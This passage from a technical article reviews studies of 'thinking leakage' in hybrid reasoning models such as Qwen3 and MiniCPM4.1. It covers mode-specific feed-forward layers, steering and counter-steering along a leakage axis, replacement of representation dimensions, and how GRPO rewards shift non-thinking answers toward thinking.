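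The final recipe used two stages and 140,000 examples. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. But on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, non-thinking accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as reflection words fell from 24,653 to 4,017. Many of the correct answers on MMLU-STEM had probably depended on the leaked reasoning, so developers who remove leakage will probably lose some accuracy too.

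### Separate feed-forward layers for each mode

Several of the same researchers tried changing the network itself in April 2026. *Path-Lock Expert* gives each mode its own set of feed-forward layers, which starts as a copy of a finished model's. The last mode instruction in the prompt selects one set for the whole answer, and each fine-tuning example updates only its own mode's set and the parts that both modes share. The model takes about 1.67 times as much storage, but generating a token takes no more compute because only one set runs.

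They compared this design with an ordinary network trained by the earlier two-stage recipe. Both models started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the table gives their results on the 2024 AIME.

| Network | Thinking accuracy | Non-thinking accuracy | Non-thinking tokens | Reflection words per non-thinking answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 61.3% | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

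The new design also shortened non-thinking answers on three easier or less mathematical tests. Accuracy on those tests changed by less than one point, so the accuracy gain was specific to the hardest mathematics.

A larger improvement in Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.3% to 26.0% on the AIME, is harder to interpret because better data may account for some of it. The researchers say they trained both networks on the same data, but the ordinary network's scores on MATH-500 and MMLU-STEM match, to two decimal places, those of a model they had trained on a different dataset for their earlier paper.

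Some leakage remained, and how much depended on the starting model. Non-thinking answers averaged 0.02 reflection words with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, 0.35 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.39 with the hybrid Qwen3-4B. The researchers suspect that reasoning habits persist in the shared attention layers. However, the non-thinking feed-forward layers also begin as copies of the starting model's, so the habits could persist there too.

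The researchers also trained one model for thinking and another for non-thinking, then merged their weights. The merged model lost much of its accuracy in mathematics and still reasoned in non-thinking mode. Zou's medical model behaved similarly after two adapters were merged.

### One model or two

Alibaba has changed its mind twice about putting both modes in one model. Qwen3 combined them in April 2025, but in July the company released separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions. Willison (2025) called this a reversal in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*. Junyang Lin, Qwen's former lead, writes in *From reasoning to agentic thinking* that the split let teams solve each mode's data and training problems more cleanly. TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失* reports that many customers also wanted cheap, controllable answers for bulk work.

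Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, put the thinking and non-thinking modes back in one model. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* describes a single model that thinks by default, though the 2-billion-parameter version answers directly by default, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-2B*. Other developers had kept the modes together. Lin's examples are Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

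### The direction from non-thinking to thinking

Researchers often train hybrid models further in non-thinking mode, hoping for better answers with little compute. In September 2026, Liu and Honavar asked how much of the improvement comes from *thinking leakage*, by which they mean greater use of reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode.

They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model, only in non-thinking mode. They used three methods: GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers; fine-tuning on written reasoning; and self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They tested the models on 120 competition problems, with 16 answers per problem.

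Their main tool is a direction in the model's internal states, which they call the *leakage axis*. They ran the original model in both modes, averaged its internal states at layer 20 over the tokens it wrote, and subtracted:

v = h̄_thinking − h̄_non-thinking

After training, they averaged the non-thinking states again and measured how far they had moved along v:

Δπ = ⟨h̄_trained − h̄_non-thinking, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

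Here h̄_trained is the trained model's average state in non-thinking mode. A value of 0 means no movement toward thinking, and 1 means movement across the whole gap.

In Qwen3-8B, 500 steps of GRPO moved the average non-thinking state by 66% of the original gap and the average thinking state by only 10%. The gap narrowed mainly because non-thinking moved toward thinking. Across all checkpoints, those whose movement aligned better with the axis tended to have higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

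Better answers might simply look more like thinking, so Liu and Honavar tested cause and effect by steering the original model in non-thinking mode. At every token it wrote, they added a multiple of v to its layer-20 state:

h ← h + αv

| Accuracy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | MiniCPM4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, non-thinking | 17.8% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| Original model, non-thinking, best steering | 45.1% | 42.2% | 46.1% |
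| Best trained checkpoint, non-thinking | 47.2% | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| Original model, thinking | 55.7% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Steering thus reproduced 92–110% of the best improvement from training without changing any weights. But the comparison favors steering, because the best results for the Qwen models came at α = 2, twice the distance between the modes. GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B only about 0.65 of that distance. Steering the original model that far gives an estimated gain of 9.5 points, about a third of the 29.4 points gained through training.

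### Counter-steering and the leakage ratio

The reverse experiment starts from a trained model and takes away the movement it acquired:

h ← h − Δπ · v

This returns the model's average position on the axis to where it was before training, but leaves its weights and all other movement in place. Liu and Honavar call this *counter-steering*, and use it to define the *leakage ratio*:

λ = (Y_trained − Y_counter-steered) / (Y_trained − Y_original)

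Each Y is an accuracy in non-thinking mode. The original Qwen3-8B scored 17.8%. After 500 steps of GRPO it scored 47.2%, and counter-steering lowered that to 34.9%. The ratio is therefore (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8), or 0.42.

Liu and Honavar calculated the ratio for nine checkpoints that had clearly improved and had moved toward thinking. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 and averaged about 0.55, so 42–79% of the improvement depended on movement along the axis. Several checkpoints came from the same training run, so the nine results are not all independent.

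A high ratio does not necessarily mean that a method causes more leakage, as the Qwen3-8B results show.

| Training method | Total gain (points) | Lost under counter-steering | Remaining gain | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 500 steps | 29.4 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 23.9 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 0.63 |
| Self-distillation | 15.3 | 12.1 | 3.2 | 0.79 |

GRPO and self-distillation gained almost the same amount through the leakage axis. Self-distillation has the higher ratio because it achieved so little else.

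### Controls for steering, and the question of damage

Counter-steering could lower accuracy just by disrupting the model, so Liu and Honavar repeated the experiment with random directions and a *reference direction*. The reference direction runs from the average non-thinking state to the average state while the model writes out its clean solution after thinking. Movement in this direction would suggest better direct answers rather than more deliberation. For each direction, they removed however much the trained model had moved along it.

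| Movement removed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | MiniCPM4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| Along the leakage axis | 34.9% | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| Along the reference direction | 45.9% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| Along a random direction | 45.5% | 43.0% | 44.9% |

These controls are weaker than they look because they removed very little from the Qwen models. Qwen3-8B moved only 0.07 along the reference direction, out of a total movement of 10.5, and a random direction would capture only about 0.16 by chance. Removing so little could hardly have hurt the model, whatever the direction. The reference control is informative only in MiniCPM4.1-8B, where the movement was about half as large as along the leakage axis and removing it did no harm. A random push as large as the one along the leakage axis would have tested for damage more directly.

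The reference control for forward steering is better. With α = 1, steering along the leakage axis raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17.8% to 33.5%. The same multiple of the reference direction was a larger push, but it lowered accuracy to 15.9%. It also made the answers about half as long, so it did affect the model.

Counter-steering did some damage, as more answers got stuck repeating themselves. In the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, which has the highest leakage ratio, the share rose from 4.8% to 28.2%, well above the original model's 7.9%. Liu and Honavar acknowledge that part of the lost accuracy is due to disruption, but 91% of the average loss remained when they counted only answers that ended normally. Most of the questions that led to repetition were also ones on which the original model had repeated itself, which suggests a return to old behaviour more than a new fault.

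Liu and Honavar also point to two checkpoints that had moved away from thinking and got worse during training. Counter-steering them toward thinking raised the accuracy of each by 1.7 points. This shows that the direction of steering matters, but steering away from thinking could still itself do damage.

The leakage ratio of 0.42 may be too high. When Liu and Honavar pushed the original Qwen3-8B away from thinking by the full distance between the modes, its accuracy fell from 17.8% to 11.1%, even though it had no leakage from training to remove. The push may have removed some deliberation that the model's non-thinking mode already used, or it may have damaged the model. If all of that loss was damage, and the GRPO-trained model suffers the same amount per unit of distance, then damage accounts for about 4 of the 12.3 points the trained model lost, and the leakage ratio falls to about 0.28.

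Forward steering avoids this problem, because damage would not make a model better at mathematics. For each checkpoint, Liu and Honavar estimated how much the original model gains when steered as far as training had moved it. Dividing these estimates by the total gains gives shares of about 28% to 73% for the same nine checkpoints. This range is somewhat lower than 42–79% but still supports a large causal role for leakage.

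### Replacing eight dimensions

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues studied the same question with a more precise intervention, training Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO in non-thinking mode. As Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer.

To find what separates the modes, Zhu and colleagues ran the same answers through the original model twice, once after each kind of prompt. Because the text was identical, any difference in the internal states came from the prompt. Liu and Honavar had averaged over different answers in each mode, which mixed the effect of the mode with the effect of the text. At each layer, Zhu and colleagues kept the average difference and the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation. These eight directions form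 the columns of a matrix Q.

They then let one model write an answer while another processed the same tokens, and replaced only the part of the first model's state that lies in those eight dimensions:

h_writer ← h_writer + QQᵀ(h_other − h_writer)

When the trained model writes and the original model supplies the replacement, the replacement undoes the effect of training in the eight dimensions and leaves the other 4,088 alone. Swapping the roles transfers that effect to the original model. The researchers made the replacement at every layer except the last.

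| What the researchers replaced | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dimensions that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight dimensions with the most general variation | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random dimensions | −3% | 10% |
| Only the average difference between the modes | 22% | not tested |

In this experiment, the trained model scored 0.411 and the original 0.189. The main replacement lowered the trained model's score to 0.244. These scores are rough because each condition produced only 180 answers. The random control is weak here too, because eight random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little of the difference between the models. The dimensions with the most general variation provide a more demanding comparison, which Zhu and colleagues had chosen as their main one before they saw any AIME results.

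Damage is a less likely explanation here than with counter-steering. The replacement values are ones the original model produces for the same text, and every answer finished within the token limit. The reverse replacement also raised the original model's score from 0.189 to 0.300, which damage can't explain.

The average difference alone accounted for much less than all eight dimensions did. Liu and Honavar's single axis may therefore miss part of the leakage, although the two studies defined and manipulated their directions differently.

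### Scaling the update

Training changes a model's weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. If ΔW mainly moves the model toward thinking, adding a larger multiple of ΔW should move it further in that direction. Zhu and colleagues set Qwen3-8B's weights to W₀ + cΔW without further training and tested the model in non-thinking mode.

| c | Accuracy | Answers that close a reasoning block | Answers that finish within 32,768 tokens |
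|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 51% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 41% | 34% |

Accuracy peaked at 0.72, below the original model's thinking-mode score of 0.74. The scaled models also changed in a way that a general improvement in mathematics would not produce. They began to write the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed the block and the training reward did not depend on the marker. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers. In the scaled models, it typically came 91% of the way through an answer, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode.

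The direction appeared early in training. After 15 steps, accuracy was only 0.19, but multiplying that small update by seven raised it to 0.68.

These tests are better evidence of the direction of training than of the behavior of the trained model, which never wrote the marker. The ceiling of 0.74 is also uncertain. At c = 3, 18% of the answers ran out of tokens, which may have lowered the score. But the researchers chose the best value of c using the same 90 problems on which they report results, which tends to inflate the maximum.

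### Why the reward favours thinking

The reward in this training depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it is not obvious why it should bring back thinking. Zhu and colleagues traced the effect to the way GRPO compares answers. The model writes five answers to a question, and each gets a reward r of +1 or −1. GRPO then weights each answer by its *advantage*:

A = (r − mean reward of the five) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

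Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the other four are wrong.

The researchers measured how much an answer resembles thinking by comparing the probability the original model gives that answer after a thinking prompt with the probability it gives the same answer after a non-thinking prompt. The last two columns of the table give the chance that an answer resembles thinking more than a random answer from the full set of sampled answers does.

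| Correct answers out of five | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Resemblance if correct | Resemblance if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5% | 38.0% |

Answers to hard questions look more like thinking, and GRPO gives the largest weights to correct answers to those questions. Within each row, correct answers also look more like thinking than wrong ones do, though the differences are small, between 1.6 and 5.9 percentage points. These differences matter more than the one between hard and easy questions, because the advantages for each question add up to zero, so training contrasts correct and wrong answers to the same question.

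To check whether such small differences can move the model, Zhu and colleagues applied a single gradient step to the original Qwen3-8B. This moved it 0.0075 of the way from non-thinking to thinking. Shuffling the advantages among the five answers to each question gave −0.0022, and rewarding every answer equally gave 0.0006, so the movement came from which answers the training rewarded, not from training on the model's own text. The full run had 67 steps of four updates each and moved the model 0.56 of the way. Repeated updates could easily add up to that, even if later ones had much less effect than the first.

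The model sometimes deliberates a little in non-thinking mode, which makes its answers correct more often. GRPO reinforces any behavior that correlates with correct answers, and the reward does not encourage keeping the modes separate.

Fine-tuning on written reasoning leaks more directly, because the model copies text that looks like thinking. In Liu and Honavar's Qwen models, its full effect appeared by the earliest checkpoint, whereas the effect of GRPO grew throughout training. The style of the examples also mattered. In MiniCPM4.1-8B, which words its reasoning differently, most checkpoints trained on the same examples became less accurate and moved away from thinking.

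### New capability or new access

Leakage can still be useful. Liu and Honavar note that Xinyu Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen3-4B in 2025 and interpreted it as training that unlocks latent reasoning. On this reading, the source of an improvement doesn't matter to users. Unlocking reasoning would be progress if a model could not reason well in any mode before training. But users of a hybrid model could already get that reasoning by switching to thinking mode, where it was never suppressed.

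A new capability should let the trained model solve problems that the original cannot solve in either mode, given the same number of tokens and attempts. Neither study found an overall gain of this kind. Zhu and colleagues' scaled models stayed just below thinking-mode accuracy. Liu and Honavar's best GRPO checkpoint for Qwen3-8B, when steered further toward thinking, reached 55.3%, compared with 55.7% for thinking mode. Across Liu and Honavar's nine checkpoints, the questions that improved most with training tended to be those the original model answered better in thinking mode.

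Some of the improvement may be a real gain in efficiency. The GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B reached 47.2% with an average of 9,293 tokens per answer. The original model used 14,587 tokens to reach 45.1% when steered, and 17,782 to reach 55.7% in thinking mode. Training had limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have taught the model to reason more concisely. More concise reasoning could account for some of the 17.1 points that remained after counter-steering, though Liu and Honavar caution that those points may also include leakage their single axis did not capture.

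They suggest comparing the trained models with the original model in thinking mode at several token limits. If the original scored well below 47% when limited to about 9,300 tokens per answer, training would have improved how well the model uses a limited number of tokens. If it scored about the same, a user could have got the same result by switching the original model to thinking mode and setting a token limit.
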